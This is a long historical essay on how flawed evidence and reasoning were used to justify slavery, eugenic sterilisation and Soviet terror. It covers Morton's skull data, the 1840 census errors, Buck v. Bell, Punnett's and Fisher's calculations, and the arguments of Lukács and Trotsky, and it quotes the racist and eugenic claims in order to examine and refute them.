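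In *The fault in his seeds*, Mitchell (2018) reports finding some of the missing figures, which Morton had handwritten in his own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Where Morton had measured the same skull both ways, the average rise was 1.9 cubic inches for Africans and 3.4 for Caucasians, the reverse of what Gould suspected. Mitchell thinks Gould was misled because the two sets of averages describe different skulls, since Morton had borrowed many in 1839 and never remeasured them. The new comparison covers only five of the 29 African skulls, so it can't clear Morton completely, but there is now no good evidence that he packed the seed unfairly.

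Accurate measurements did not strengthen the case for racial hierarchy. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had published a similar study in 1836, using millet seed and 248 skulls. He never calculated averages, but Mitchell did, and they fall in nearly the same order as Morton's, with Europeans at 39.6 ounces of seed and Africans at 37.2. Tiedemann instead compared the ranges, which were 25 to 54 ounces for African skulls and 28 to 57 for European ones. He concluded that nothing in the brain justified placing black people below Europeans, and went on to condemn the slave trade. Neither Morton nor Tiedemann explained his choice of averages or ranges. Overlapping ranges do not prove that two averages are equal, so Tiedemann also claimed too much, but he was right that race is a poor predictor of a person's skull size.

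Even accurate skull measurements would not by themselves show differences in intelligence. Morton made no allowance for sex or height, and Lewis and colleagues note that average skull capacity seems to depend largely on climate. Morton's ranking also changed. In his final figures of 1849, Africans had risen from last place to third of five, above Mongolians and Native Americans, but no one argued for freeing slaves on that basis.

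Even a real difference in intelligence would not have justified slavery. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves and had suspected that black people were less able, admitted this in an 1809 letter to the French abolitionist Henri Grégoire. He wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made Newton the owner of other people.

### The census of 1840

Skulls could not show how black people fared in freedom, but the census of 1840 seemed to. For the first time, Congress told the marshals to count people who were "insane or idiots", with separate columns for white and "coloured" people. Edward Jarvis, a physician from Massachusetts, later tabulated the printed returns:

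| | Black residents | Listed as insane or idiots | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 1,355 | 94 | 14 |
| Massachusetts | 8,669 | 200 | 43 |
| New York | 50,031 | 194 | 258 |
| All free states and territories | 171,894 | 1,189 | 145 |
| Louisiana | 193,954 | 45 | 4,310 |
| All slave states | 2,701,491 | 1,734 | 1,558 |

By these figures, insanity was almost eleven times as common among black people in the free states as in the slave states. The white rates were nearly the same in both regions, at one in 995 and one in 945, so the climate did not seem to be the cause. In June 1843, a writer discussing the figures in the *Southern Literary Messenger*, a Richmond journal, predicted that general emancipation would "prove fatal to the emancipated race" and called slaves the happiest class on the continent (quoted in Library of Virginia, 2020).

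Jarvis at first believed the census figures too. In September 1842, while practising in Louisville, Kentucky, he wrote in a Boston medical journal that slavery spared people some of the "dangers of active self-direction". Whoriskey (2020), a journalist who went through Jarvis's papers, found that Jarvis had noticed at once that the census missed many insane people. But Jarvis assumed that errors in opposite directions would cancel out. He published his first doubts that November. Thirty years later, he recalled in *Autobiography of Edward Jarvis* that the figures had "staggered him" from the moment he saw them, but his first article does not support this.

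Jarvis published his full correction, *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States*, in January 1844. Instead of using the state totals, he compared the number of insane black people the census listed in each town with the number of black residents. The census listed six insane black people in Scarborough, Maine, but no black residents. It listed 133 in Worcester, Massachusetts, whom Jarvis knew to be the white patients of the state asylum. Removing them reduced the Massachusetts count from 200 to 67 and the state's rate from one in 43 to one in 129.

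Jarvis then wrote a memorial to Congress for the American Statistical Association, which he and two colleagues signed in November 1844. Its tables list 32 Maine towns where the census had counted a total of eight black residents but 69 of the state's 94 insane black people. The three men also examined the marshals' manuscripts in Boston. One deputy marshal had recorded 133 black lunatics in the household of the Worcester asylum's superintendent on one page and no black people there on another. The memorial asked Congress to correct the census or disown it.

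Free black New Yorkers had sent the Senate a memorial of their own in May. *Protest Against Racism* identifies the physician James McCune Smith as its author. Smith calculated how the errors affected the national figure. In the towns that listed more insane black people than black residents, the surplus came to 213. Adding the 133 patients from Worcester made 346 people who could not have been both black and insane. Smith subtracted them from 1,199, his total for the free states (Jarvis's column adds up to 1,189), leaving 853, or about one in 200.

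One in 200 is still nearly eight times the rate for the slave states, but this method catches only arithmetically impossible entries. It would miss the error if a marshal listed one white patient as black in a town with twenty black residents. Smith therefore looked for independent counts. The physician of Maine's asylum said the state had fewer than five insane black people. The asylum for New York County held 17 black patients, about one for every thousand black residents, which is close to the white rate.

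A small amount of carelessness could have produced the whole pattern. The free states had about 56 white residents for every black one. If the marshals put one insane white person in ten into the wrong column, they added about a thousand people to the black total, which is roughly the entire excess over the white rate. The same error rate would have mattered much less in the slave states, which had fewer than two white people for every black one, and most in places like Maine, where hardly any black people lived. The form's eighty columns made such mistakes easy. Most of the black people recorded as insane appear in otherwise white households, according to the historian Patricia Cline Cohen, whose work the Valley of the Shadow summarises in *Mistakes in the U.S. Censuses*. The novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe later called the census a deliberate falsification, but the Massachusetts manuscripts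 suggest that the pattern came from clerical errors made in the North.

### Calhoun's use of the figures

Calhoun cited the census three months after Jarvis had published his correction. Britain had said that it wished to see slavery abolished in Texas, and the United States had just signed a treaty to annex the territory. On 18 April 1844, Calhoun wrote to Richard Pakenham, the British minister in Washington, that abolition would harm the people it was supposed to help. In the free states, he wrote, one black person in 96 was deaf and dumb, blind, insane or an idiot, against one in 672 in the slave states. When he added paupers and prisoners, the figures were one in six and one in 154. He contrasted Maine, at one in twelve, with Florida, at one in 1,105. The edition *Letter from John C. Calhoun to Richard Pakenham (1844)* suggests that the letter hurt Calhoun's cause by helping to defeat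 the treaty in the Senate.

The State Department was responsible for the census, so Calhoun had to check it. He first told the House of Representatives that nobody had discovered any gross or material errors. When Congress insisted, he gave the review to William Weaver, a slaveholder who had run the census. In his report of January 1845, Weaver admitted the mistake at Worcester, said Jarvis had misread 11 of the 79 impossible entries, and explained most of the others as "wanderers and vagrants" with no fixed home. But the law required marshals to count the insane from among the people they had already counted as residents, so an insane wanderer should have appeared in both columns.

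Weaver also argued that errors were equally likely in either direction and would cancel out. Jarvis had made the same assumption in 1842, but it fails when one group is 56 times as large as the other. If marshals put a tenth of each group's insane in the wrong column, about a thousand white people would be counted as black and fewer than twenty black people as white.

Calhoun endorsed the report and told Congress again that emancipation would be a curse to the slaves. A House committee under the former president John Quincy Adams met at least twice that winter, but Congress never corrected the figures. A Georgian told Jarvis privately that they were wrong but too useful for Southern politicians to give up. The recorded rate in the North fell steeply at the next census, in 1850. In France, a medical geographer named Boudin had used the figures to argue that cold weather drives Africans mad.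 When Jarvis met him in Paris in 1860 and explained the mistake, Boudin thanked him and promised to correct his next edition.

### Cartwright's diagnosis

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that slaves who ran away had a mental illness, which he named drapetomania. He blamed both masters who treated their slaves as equals and cruel ones. To prevent it, he advised keeping slaves well fed and submissive, and whipping any who became sullen without a reason. Northern doctors ridiculed the idea, though it found readers in the South.

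The many thousands of people who had run away were the best evidence against the claim that slaves were content. Cartwright called running away a symptom of disease. Because he took staying as a sign of contentment and fleeing as a sign of illness, nothing a slave did could count as evidence against slavery. He described no other sign of the disease that would let a doctor tell a sick runaway from one who simply wanted to be free.

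### Douglass, Firmin and Du Bois

Frederick Douglass answered Morton, Nott and Gliddon in July 1854 in an address at Western Reserve College in Ohio, "The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered". He said that their books showed Europeans with noble faces and Africans with the most degraded faces the artist could find, and left out educated black people altogether. He also thought they had mistaken the effects of poverty for racial traits. In Ireland in the 1840s he had seen starving labourers whose faces and posture reminded him of plantation slaves, while prosperous Irish people looked nothing like them. He explained the motive by saying that a man who oppresses others will look for the justification in their character.

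Douglass believed that all people shared one origin, and spent much of the address defending this. Near the end, he argued that even if he were wrong and God had created the African separately, this would not justify slavery, because "human rights stand upon a common basis". His case against slavery therefore did not depend on winning the argument about skulls or about Egypt, where some of his own claims were weak.

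Craniology outlived American slavery, and when the Haitian lawyer Anténor Firmin joined the Anthropological Society of Paris in 1884, many of its members still took the inferiority of black people for granted. He replied the next year with *The Equality of the Human Races*, whose title reverses that of a well-known book by the French aristocrat Arthur de Gobineau. Firmin went through the anthropologists' own tables and showed that the order of the races changed with the feature measured and the person measuring it. He argued that their hierarchy must therefore have come from something other than the measurements. He explained differences in achievement by history and opportunity, and pointed to Haitian writers and statesmen whose grandparents had been slaves. These examples refuted the claim that black people were incapable of such work, though they could not show that two populations have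 the same average ability. Firmin also revived Tiedemann's conclusion and, in a line that Mitchell quotes, predicted "increasingly convincing proof that Tiedemann was right".

By the 1890s the argument had shifted from skull measurements to death rates. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* in 1896. He showed that black Americans died much younger than white Americans, especially of tuberculosis, and argued that their health had been better under slavery. He reasoned that because black and white people lived in the same cities, the cause had to be hereditary, and that black Americans would eventually die out. Prudential had a financial interest in these claims because it already paid smaller benefits to black policyholders for the same premiums.

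W. E. B. Du Bois, then a young sociologist, reviewed the book in 1897. He accepted that the death rates were high but denied that race explained them. Black people in those cities had worse housing, lower wages and less medical care than their white neighbours, and Hoffman had not accounted for these differences. Several European cities had death rates just as high, yet nobody concluded that their inhabitants were a dying race. Du Bois also objected to treating millions of people as a single case. Since emancipation some black families had prospered while others had sunk deeper into poverty, so an average misrepresented both groups. Hoffman's forecast also failed. The black population had already grown from 4.4 million in 1860 to about 7.5 million in 1890, and it kept growing. Deaths from tuberculosis fell steeply over the next half-century, too fast for any change in heredity to explain.

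## Why did eugenics convince scientists, judges and reformers?

Hoffman had attributed the death rates of black Americans to heredity. Eugenicists also attributed poverty, crime and low intelligence among both white and black people to heredity, and concluded that the state should influence who had children.

### The argument for sterilisation

Most of the debate concerned feeblemindedness, a vague label of the time for supposed hereditary mental deficiency. Doctors applied it to people with severe disabilities, but also to some who had merely done badly at school or had a child outside marriage. The argument for sterilising them went roughly like this:

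1. Feeblemindedness is hereditary, so better schools and housing cannot get rid of it.
2. Feebleminded people have more children than other people.
3. Their numbers will therefore grow, and crime, poverty and public spending will grow too.
4. A state may demand sacrifices from some people to protect everyone.
5. Sterilisation is a small sacrifice, and a sterilised person can leave the institution and live outside it.
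6. The state may therefore sterilise feebleminded people.

British campaigners usually asked only for voluntary sterilisation, while many American laws allowed compulsion.

The case for eugenics began with what looked like ordinary genetics. Francis Galton had argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that talent runs in families, because eminent men had so many eminent relatives. After biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on peas in 1900, geneticists traced colour blindness, haemophilia and a condition that shortens the fingers through many families, and found the patterns that Mendel's laws predict. It was reasonable to wonder whether mental deficiency was inherited in the same way. In *Evolution and Genetics* (1925), the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan accepted the findings on all three conditions but doubted almost everything eugenicists said about the mind.

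Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a New Jersey institution for feebleminded children, seemed to have proof that feeblemindedness was inherited. He collected the pedigrees of 327 of the institution's children and argued that the trait was recessive, meaning that it appears only in people who inherit the relevant gene variant from both parents. In *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* thought the pedigrees were complete enough for readers to draw their own conclusions.

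The biologist Charles Davenport ran the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which a railway heiress and later the Carnegie Institution funded. He saw simple inheritance almost everywhere. Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, recounts that Davenport published pedigrees purporting to show that pellagra, a disease caused by poor diet, was inherited, and that he explained the love of the sea in naval families as a sex-linked recessive trait.

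The evidence for the second and third steps was weaker. Professional families in Britain were having fewer children than poorer ones. This troubled the statistician Ronald Fisher, who blamed the fall of ancient civilisations on the same pattern. But Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, point out that later data did not support a simple inverse relation between IQ and fertility. Many early surveys had asked schoolchildren how many brothers and sisters they had, which left out adults without children.

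In 1929 a British government committee reported that the number of "mental defectives" had almost doubled in two decades, which sounded like an epidemic. The count would probably have risen even without one, because the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 required local authorities to look for such people.

### Support from left and right

Conservatives could conclude from this argument that poverty came from bad heredity and that poor relief would only make it worse. Socialists could conclude that reproduction, like industry, was too important to leave unplanned. Karl Pearson, the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, was a socialist. Fisher was a conservative who wanted family allowances to rise with income, so that professional couples would not become poorer by having children.

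The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, later a Communist, criticised the eugenics movement's class bias but kept its goal. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 1924 essay in which he mocked eugenicists who fought the evils of inequality "by perpetuating that inequality". He also wrote that many of the things done in America in the name of eugenics were about as justified by science as the Inquisition was by the gospels. Yet in 1939 he and 22 other geneticists signed a manifesto on how to improve the world's population genetically. They thought a few generations could bring the average person nearly up to the level of the best people then living, if society first became more equal.

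Reformers had their own reasons for supporting eugenics. Woodrow Wilson signed a sterilisation law in 1911 as governor of New Jersey. In Massachusetts, the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children wanted to confine feebleminded women until they were past childbearing. It called this "humane and effective, and a good financial investment" in a pamphlet that *Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* reprints in part. Sterilisation could seem kinder than decades in an institution.

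Some scientists also benefited from the movement. While Fisher was a young schoolteacher, the Eugenics Education Society paid his weekly train fare to London and £100 a year. He worked on some of his most important early papers in its offices. But he had helped found the Cambridge University Eugenics Society as a student, before the Education Society paid him, so the money does not explain why he believed in eugenics.

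### Buck v. Bell

Virginia based its 1924 sterilisation law on a model that Harry Laughlin, Davenport's superintendent at the Eugenics Record Office, had drafted to survive a court challenge. The state's Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded chose Carrie Buck, a young white woman, as the test case. It claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feebleminded.

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion contains most of the eugenic argument. He accepted Virginia's finding that heredity plays an important part in insanity and imbecility. He also repeated its claim that many inmates would be a menace if released as they were, but could be released safely and support themselves if sterilised. He then argued that since the country sometimes asks its best citizens to die in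 war, it would be strange if it could not ask a smaller sacrifice of people "who already sap the strength of the State" to avoid being "swamped with incompetence".

Holmes used compulsory vaccination as a precedent. Karst (1986), in *Buck v. Bell 274 U.S. 200 (1927)*, quotes Holmes's claim that the principle behind it "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". His best-known sentence is "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Buck's lawyer had also objected that the sterilization law applied only to people in institutions. Holmes called equal protection "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments" and replied that a law does enough if it does all it can.

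Both comparisons are weak. In the vaccination case, Massachusetts had fined a man five dollars for refusing a vaccine during a smallpox outbreak, but nobody vaccinated him by force. The vaccine would also have protected him, whereas Buck gained nothing from the operation except her release, which the state could have granted anyway. The argument from war is far too broad, because if a state that may send soldiers to die may also impose any lesser sacrifice, it could take a healthy person's kidney.

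The factual evidence was even weaker. Buck's lawyer, a former director of the colony, called no witnesses. Laughlin gave written evidence about the family without having met them. The evidence against Buck's daughter was mainly a social worker's impression that the baby, then about seven months old, did not look quite normal. The girl later made her school's honour roll and died at eight. Holmes accepted the lower courts' findings, as appeal judges usually do. By 1927 several scientists had published good reasons to distrust family pedigrees like Buck's, but none of them testified for her. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons (Berns, 1953).

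British evidence also cast doubt on the promise that sterilised people could leave institutions. In *Some Points on the Care and Treatment of Mental Defectives*, the physician H. L. Ormerod (1928) reported an estimate that sterilisation alone would allow institutions to discharge at most 3 to 5 per cent of their inmates. The rest would still need care or supervision.

### Punnett's 8,000 years and Fisher's 17 per cent

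Even if feeblemindedness were a simple recessive trait, it wasn't clear that sterilisation would reduce it much. Reginald Punnett, professor of genetics at Cambridge, calculated the likely effect in 1917 with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy.

Suppose that a fraction *q* of all the copies of a gene are the harmful variant, and that people choose their partners without regard to it. Then *q*² of the population inherit two harmful copies and have the trait, while 2*q*(1 − *q*) carry one copy and seem unaffected. If nobody with the trait has children, the next generation can inherit the variant only from carriers. Half the gene copies that carriers pass on are harmful, so the new frequency is

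*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

After *n* generations it is *q* / (1 + *nq*). Punnett began with one affected person in 100, which makes *q* equal to 0.1:

| Generations in which no affected person has children | Frequency of the variant | Affected people per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.0909 | 826 |
| 3 | 0.0769 | 592 |
| 22 | 0.0313 | about 100 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 10 |
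| 306 | 0.0032 | 1 |

The first tenfold fall in the trait's frequency takes 22 generations, the second another 68 and the third another 216. The decline slows because the variant survives in carriers. When one person in 100 has the trait, 18 in 100 are carriers, and affected people hold only a tenth of the harmful copies. That share drops to a hundredth when one person in 10,000 has the trait.

Punnett's best-known figure comes from a different starting point. In the passage that Aylward and colleagues quote, he put the US rate at 3 per 1,000 and wrote that reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would need "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years". The formula gives 298 generations, or about 8,000 years at 27 years per generation.

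Opponents of sterilisation quoted Punnett for years, although he was a eugenicist. He had concluded only that sterilising affected people was too slow, and that eugenicists should find a way to identify carriers and restrict their reproduction too. If 3 people in 1,000 were affected, about 100 in 1,000 would be carriers.

Fisher replied in the *Eugenics Review* in 1924, using Punnett's own assumptions to calculate how far the trait would fall in one generation. The gene's frequency drops from 0.1 to 0.0909, which reduces the number of affected people per 100,000 from 1,000 to 826, a fall of 17.4 per cent. After three generations the fall is 40.8 per cent. Fisher's arithmetic was as sound as Punnett's, and his shorter timescale mattered more to anyone paying for institutions than what would happen over 8,000 years.

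Fisher also thought Punnett's assumptions were too pessimistic. Hardy (1908) had warned that such calculations would give different results if people did not mate at random, and Fisher argued that feebleminded people tended to marry each other. If so, more of the affected children would have affected parents, and sterilisation would work faster. He added that feeblemindedness probably had several genetic causes, and this more complicated account of heredity made eugenics look more promising to him.

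But the 17.4 per cent figure depends heavily on how common the condition is at the start. If it affects 3 in 1,000 people, the fall in the first generation is only 10 per cent (Fisher wrote "over 11"), and if it affects 1 in 10,000, the fall is 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that affected people would otherwise have as many children as anyone else, and that the programme would reach all of them.

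### The British campaign

The Eugenics Society, formerly the Eugenics Education Society, reprinted thousands of copies of Fisher's article. As its campaign for voluntary sterilisation grew, its president, the retired civil servant Sir Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer version to send to doctors. Aylward and McGuire (2025), in *Defective data*, found the letter in which Mallet said he wanted "something technical and rather difficult to understand". He wrote that it would show medical men that genetics was more complicated than they glibly assumed, and that "a mathematical formula or two would be useful". The medical subcommittee agreed unanimously.

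Mallet probably believed the figure, and he may have been right that many doctors knew little genetics. But he wanted the mathematics to be hard to follow, so that doctors would defer to Fisher even if they could not check his work. An argument that persuades people this way works equally well when it is wrong. Fisher never wrote the longer pamphlet.

In June 1930 *The Lancet* published a report by Frank Gill, who ran an institution for mental defectives in Lancashire. Gill thought sterilisation safe and sometimes desirable, but denied that it would much reduce the number of defectives, because most of their parents were ordinary people whom no such law could cover. The Society replied in July that if no defectives had children, mental defect would fall by 17 per cent in a generation, even "on the most unfavourable genetic and social assumptions". But Fisher had given a lower figure for a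 rarer trait, so the assumptions were not the most unfavourable. The Society was also proposing only a voluntary scheme, which could not stop all defectives from having children. That month Mallet called the estimate "one of the chief weapons at our disposal", and the Society featured it in a new pamphlet.

The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, of the Central Association for Mental Welfare, called the figure absurd. In his experience, only about one in twenty certified defectives had a parent who was also certified. Sterilising everyone with a certificate could therefore prevent at most 5 per cent of cases, and a voluntary scheme would prevent fewer.

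Tredgold's observation also tests Fisher's model. If one person in 100 has a recessive trait and people with it have as many children as others, 19 per cent of those affected should have at least one affected parent. The proportion should be higher if feebleminded people had unusually large families, as eugenicists believed, or tended to marry each other, as Fisher believed. Five per cent is far below that. A defender could reply that many of the parents had grown up before the 1913 Act and had never been examined. That might reconcile the low figure with the model, but it would not justify the policy, since the Society's bill covered only certified people.

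By October, Fisher observed that most members of the Society's sterilisation committee would be afraid to mention his estimate. Carlos Blacker, the Society's general secretary, told the biologist Julian Huxley that Fisher now said he had meant it only as an academic calculation, to correct opponents' use of Punnett. Blacker had been unable to find out what figure Fisher would defend in practice. The Society left the estimate out of the pamphlet's second edition. Mallet told Fisher that the estimate was the main thing dividing them from Tredgold's association, which might well support their proposals if it were dropped.

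On 21 July 1931, Major Archibald Church, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that would have let mental defectives be sterilised on their own application or that of a spouse, parent or guardian. According to the official parliamentary record, Church described them as "a burden to their parents, a misery to themselves" and, in his opinion, a menace to social life. The Evening Post (1931), a New Zealand newspaper, had reported that the novelist H. G. Wells and the Bishop of Birmingham were among the bill's supporters.

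The House of Commons rejected the sterilisation proposal by 167 votes to 89, with Labour members casting 130 of the votes against. The loss of Fisher's number cannot have been the whole reason, since the Society had stopped using it months earlier. Some opponents doubted that people legally classed as mentally deficient could knowingly consent to the operation. That objection would have applied even if sterilisation had worked exactly as Fisher calculated.

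After the defeat, Blacker began to argue that the rich could buy sterilisation privately while the poor could not. He publicised the case of "Mr H", a father of six with deformed hands and feet who wanted the operation. Mr H could plainly consent, but the 1931 bill had not covered people like him. A government committee that included Fisher later recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation for several groups, but this also failed.

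### Scientific criticism from 1913

Good criticism of the American pedigrees had been in print since 1913, when David Heron, who worked under Pearson at the Galton Laboratory in London, examined the tables of Davenport and his colleagues. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* summarises his finding that the American office had told its field workers to make a special search for the relatives the theory required. Some people who had supposedly "died early" appeared elsewhere as married, with twelve children.

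Heron's most damaging evidence came from marriages between two people classed as feebleminded. If feeblemindedness were a simple recessive trait, both parents would have two copies of the variant and all their children would be affected. He found 10 exceptions among 112 cases in one set of data and 15 among 22 in another. The American claim therefore fails, because either the trait was not a simple recessive or the field workers could not reliably tell who had it.

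Allen describes another example of circular reasoning. When two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, Davenport's school assumed that both were carriers, then searched the family history for relatives they could classify as feebleminded. Many of their descriptions were gossip. One field worker recorded a Pennsylvania man who had been dead for almost fifty years as "a peculiar, silly old fellow" because elderly neighbours said so.

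Pearson had seen a similar mistake in an English manufacturing town, where investigators found a great deal of alcoholism among the ancestors of several hundred mentally defective children and took it to be a cause. In *The Groundwork of Eugenics*, he recalls suggesting that they also study normal children from the same school districts. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether the amount of alcoholism was unusual.

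In 1916 the anthropologist Franz Boas objected that eugenicists were studying how people inherited traits without first establishing which traits were hereditary. He said they had raised "nature not nurture" to "the rank of a dogma". For example, the psychologist Carl Brigham found that recent immigrants scored worse than earlier ones on the army's intelligence tests, and concluded that the quality of immigrants was declining. In 1923 the journalist Walter Lippmann showed that scores tracked years of schooling even more closely than time since arrival, a comparison Brigham had not made. Brigham later retracted his claims.

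Laughlin told Congress in 1922 that some nationalities had an inherited tendency to crime. He had divided each nationality's share of prisoners by its share of the population, so that a score above 1 meant more prisoners than expected. Northern Europeans scored 1 or less, and southern and eastern Europeans well above 1. Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, explained in 1924 why the scores meant very little:

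- Laughlin had not allowed for age or sex. Prisons held twelve men for every woman, and many immigrant groups consisted largely of young men who had come ahead of their families. At that ratio, a nationality that was two-thirds male would score almost 1.3 even if its men and women were as law-abiding as everyone else.
- He had compared prisoners counted in 1921 with the census of 1910, which missed everyone who had immigrated since.
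- Prisons in the north-east, where many of the immigrants lived, had answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere.

Laughlin had defended the older census by saying that immigrants take some years to end up in prison. That delay may justify some adjustment, but it does not correct the other two errors.

The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who had prepared evidence against Laughlin for the same committee, attacked the genetics itself in 1924. Eugenicists assumed that each characteristic had its own gene. Jennings replied that geneticists had given up this idea ten or fifteen years earlier, and that the same genes produce very different results under different conditions. He later wrote that an adult's characteristics are no more present in the germ cells than a car is in the ore used to make it.

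Morgan made the case against the pedigrees most fully in 1925. He argued that nobody had defined where feeblemindedness begins and ends, or found out how much of it syphilis caused. Families with long histories of crime and drink had lived in conditions that "might swamp a family of average persons", so the children could have learned their parents' habits rather than inherited them. Until scientists knew how much the environment contributed, he recommended social reform before any attempt at elimination.

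Later research supported him. In 1936 a group of American neurologists led by Abraham Myerson dismissed much of the work on inherited mental disease as "entirely invalid". Two years later the physician Lionel Penrose published a survey of patients at an institution in Colchester, which showed that mental deficiency had many causes, some genetic and some not. Visiting scientists had meanwhile told the Carnegie Institution that the Eugenics Record Office was accumulating records that might never be useful. The office's funding ended on the last day of 1939.

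### Critics who were eugenicists

Several of these critics shared the goal of the people they attacked. Heron said he had the highest hopes for eugenics and feared that careless American work would discredit it. He complained that Davenport's advice, "weakness should marry strength", would spread defects by hiding them in apparently normal children. Morgan thought that eliminating "a few of the extreme disorders" might improve the average of the human race, though he admitted he had no real scientific evidence for this.

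These men were well placed to find the mistakes, because they knew the methods and wanted the subject to succeed. But they criticized the first three steps of the argument. Anyone who accepted their criticism could still believe that the state may stop some people from having children for the general good, and wait for better data. Fisher did much the same when he answered Punnett with a more realistic account of heredity.

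In a 1934 prize essay, Penrose went further and argued that no group of experts could decide which traits were desirable, since a trait harmful in one environment may be useful in another. He also pointed out that people genetically susceptible to tuberculosis fall ill only where the disease is present. Removing the infection would protect them at once, while sterilising them would take generations and leave the infection in place.

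## How did intellectuals justify terror under Lenin and Stalin?

Eugenicists claimed to know from a law of heredity who should have children. The intellectuals who defended Soviet terror appealed to a law of history. They argued that killing innocent people could be necessary to reach a society without oppression, though they rarely called the killing good. One of the ablest of them had rejected this argument shortly before he adopted it.

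### Lukács changes his mind

In December 1918 the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, then known mainly for his books on drama and the novel, published an essay against Bolshevism in a Budapest journal. He joined the Hungarian Communist Party the same month. Bell (1981) quotes the writer Lajos Kassák, who was surprised to find Lukács working for a Communist newspaper days after the article came out. By March 1919 Lukács had written a second essay, in which he defended what he had rejected in the first. Monthly Review's *Lukács and the Tragedy of Revolution* (2022) compares the two essays.

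In the first, *Bolshevism as a Moral Problem*, Lukács separates the class struggle, which Marx described as a fact about past and present societies, from the classless society, which Lukács considers an ethical goal. Marx's followers did not usually distinguish the two. If workers defeat the capitalists, they remove one ruling class, but their victory doesn't stop them from becoming the next. The middle classes had also promised to free mankind, but became oppressors after their own revolutions. Creating a free society therefore requires people who want that freedom as well as people who want to win the class struggle.

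Lukács then sets out the choice facing socialists. They can seize power at once, rule by dictatorship and terror, and trust that this last and most brutal form of class rule will abolish itself. Or they can keep to democratic means, which requires alliances with parties that do not share their goal, and perhaps a long wait, because most people do not yet want socialism. He thinks either choice could lead to terrible crimes. But he rejects the first because he cannot share the belief it depends on, that good can come from evil or, as a character in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* puts it, that people can lie their way to the truth.

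Lukács changed his mind about whether the workers' class struggle is separate from its goal. In December 1918 he had blamed Marx's debt to Hegel for blurring the difference between them. Now he credited Hegel's philosophy with overcoming that separation, and in *Tactics and Ethics* (1919) he wrote that the struggle is "at once the objective itself and its realization". If the struggle is already part of the free society, revolutionary violence is no longer an evil means to a separate good, and his question of 1918 no longer arises. He gave no evidence for the new view and did not answer his own earlier point about the middle classes.

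He also did not claim to know that the revolution would succeed. He wrote that no science could determine whether the time for socialism had come, because knowledge can show only what is possible. Yet he also wrote that a socialist who sees the possibility has "no choice and no hesitation". But if success is possible but not certain, the killing may achieve nothing, which is a strong reason to hesitate.

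Lukács held that every communist must answer for everyone who dies in the struggle as if he had killed them all himself, and that defenders of capitalism must answer in the same way for its wars. His model was Boris Savinkov, a Russian terrorist and novelist who thought that murder was unforgivable but that he had to commit it anyway, sacrificing his purity and even his soul for his brothers. Lukács concluded that only a person who accepts without reservation that murder is never permissible can commit a murder that is "truly — and tragically — moral".

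This argument is more serious than an ordinary excuse because it upholds the prohibition on murder and requires the killer to suffer for breaking it. But a killer's anguish does not show that the killing was necessary, and someone who kills for a mistaken cause may suffer just as much. A bad conscience normally gives people a reason to stop, but Lukács treats it as a sign that they are acting in the right spirit. In 1921 Ilona Duczynska, who had just left the Communist movement, reported that its leading Hungarian theoretician had told her the highest duty in communist ethics was "to accept the necessity of acting immorally". Bell takes the theoretician to be Lukács.

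Lukács became a people's commissar in the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919, which lasted about four months and killed several hundred people. Late in life he recalled that, as a political commissar at the front, he had ordered the court-martial and shooting of eight men from a battalion that had run away.

### Trotsky and Dewey on means and ends

Trotsky wrote *Terrorism and Communism* while he was commanding the Red Army. By 1938 he was in exile in Mexico, and courts in Moscow were condemning his old comrades to death for allegedly conspiring with him. Some critics on the left said he had used similar methods himself. They pointed to a 1919 decree under which the Bolsheviks held army commanders' relatives hostage. They also pointed to the naval base at Kronstadt, where the Red Army crushed a 1921 revolt by sailors who wanted free elections to the soviets. According to New Politics' *Revisiting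 Their Morals and Ours*, the criticism over Kronstadt led Trotsky to write *Their Morals and Ours* (1938).

Trotsky begins with cases that his critics accept. Few of them would blame German workers for lying to Hitler's police. Supporters of the Spanish Republic also accepted a civil war that was certain to kill old people and children, because they thought a fascist victory would be worse. They already believed that an end can justify terrible means. He adds that the moral rules supposedly binding on everyone mostly protect the ruling class and collapse once a civil war begins.

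Trotsky argued that the end must be justified too, and he justified it by saying that it increases human power over nature and abolishes the power of one person over another. He denied that this permits every means, and said revolutionaries may use only those that really lead to liberation. He argued that because workers can free themselves only by their own efforts, revolutionaries must not deceive them, set some of them against others, teach them to worship leaders or stage false trials. He could therefore condemn Stalin without condemning terror. He opposed assassination on the same grounds, since he thought it could not replace a mass movement.

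Trotsky accepted full responsibility for the hostage decree. In New International (1938), he says that it led to hardly any executions, but that its real justification was the struggle it served. He compares a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to chain a slave with a slave who uses them to break the chains, and says that only "contemptible eunuchs" would call them morally equal. He is right about the slave and the slave-owner, but the hostages were neither. The Bolsheviks held officers' wives and mothers, who had chained nobody, because of what the officers might do.

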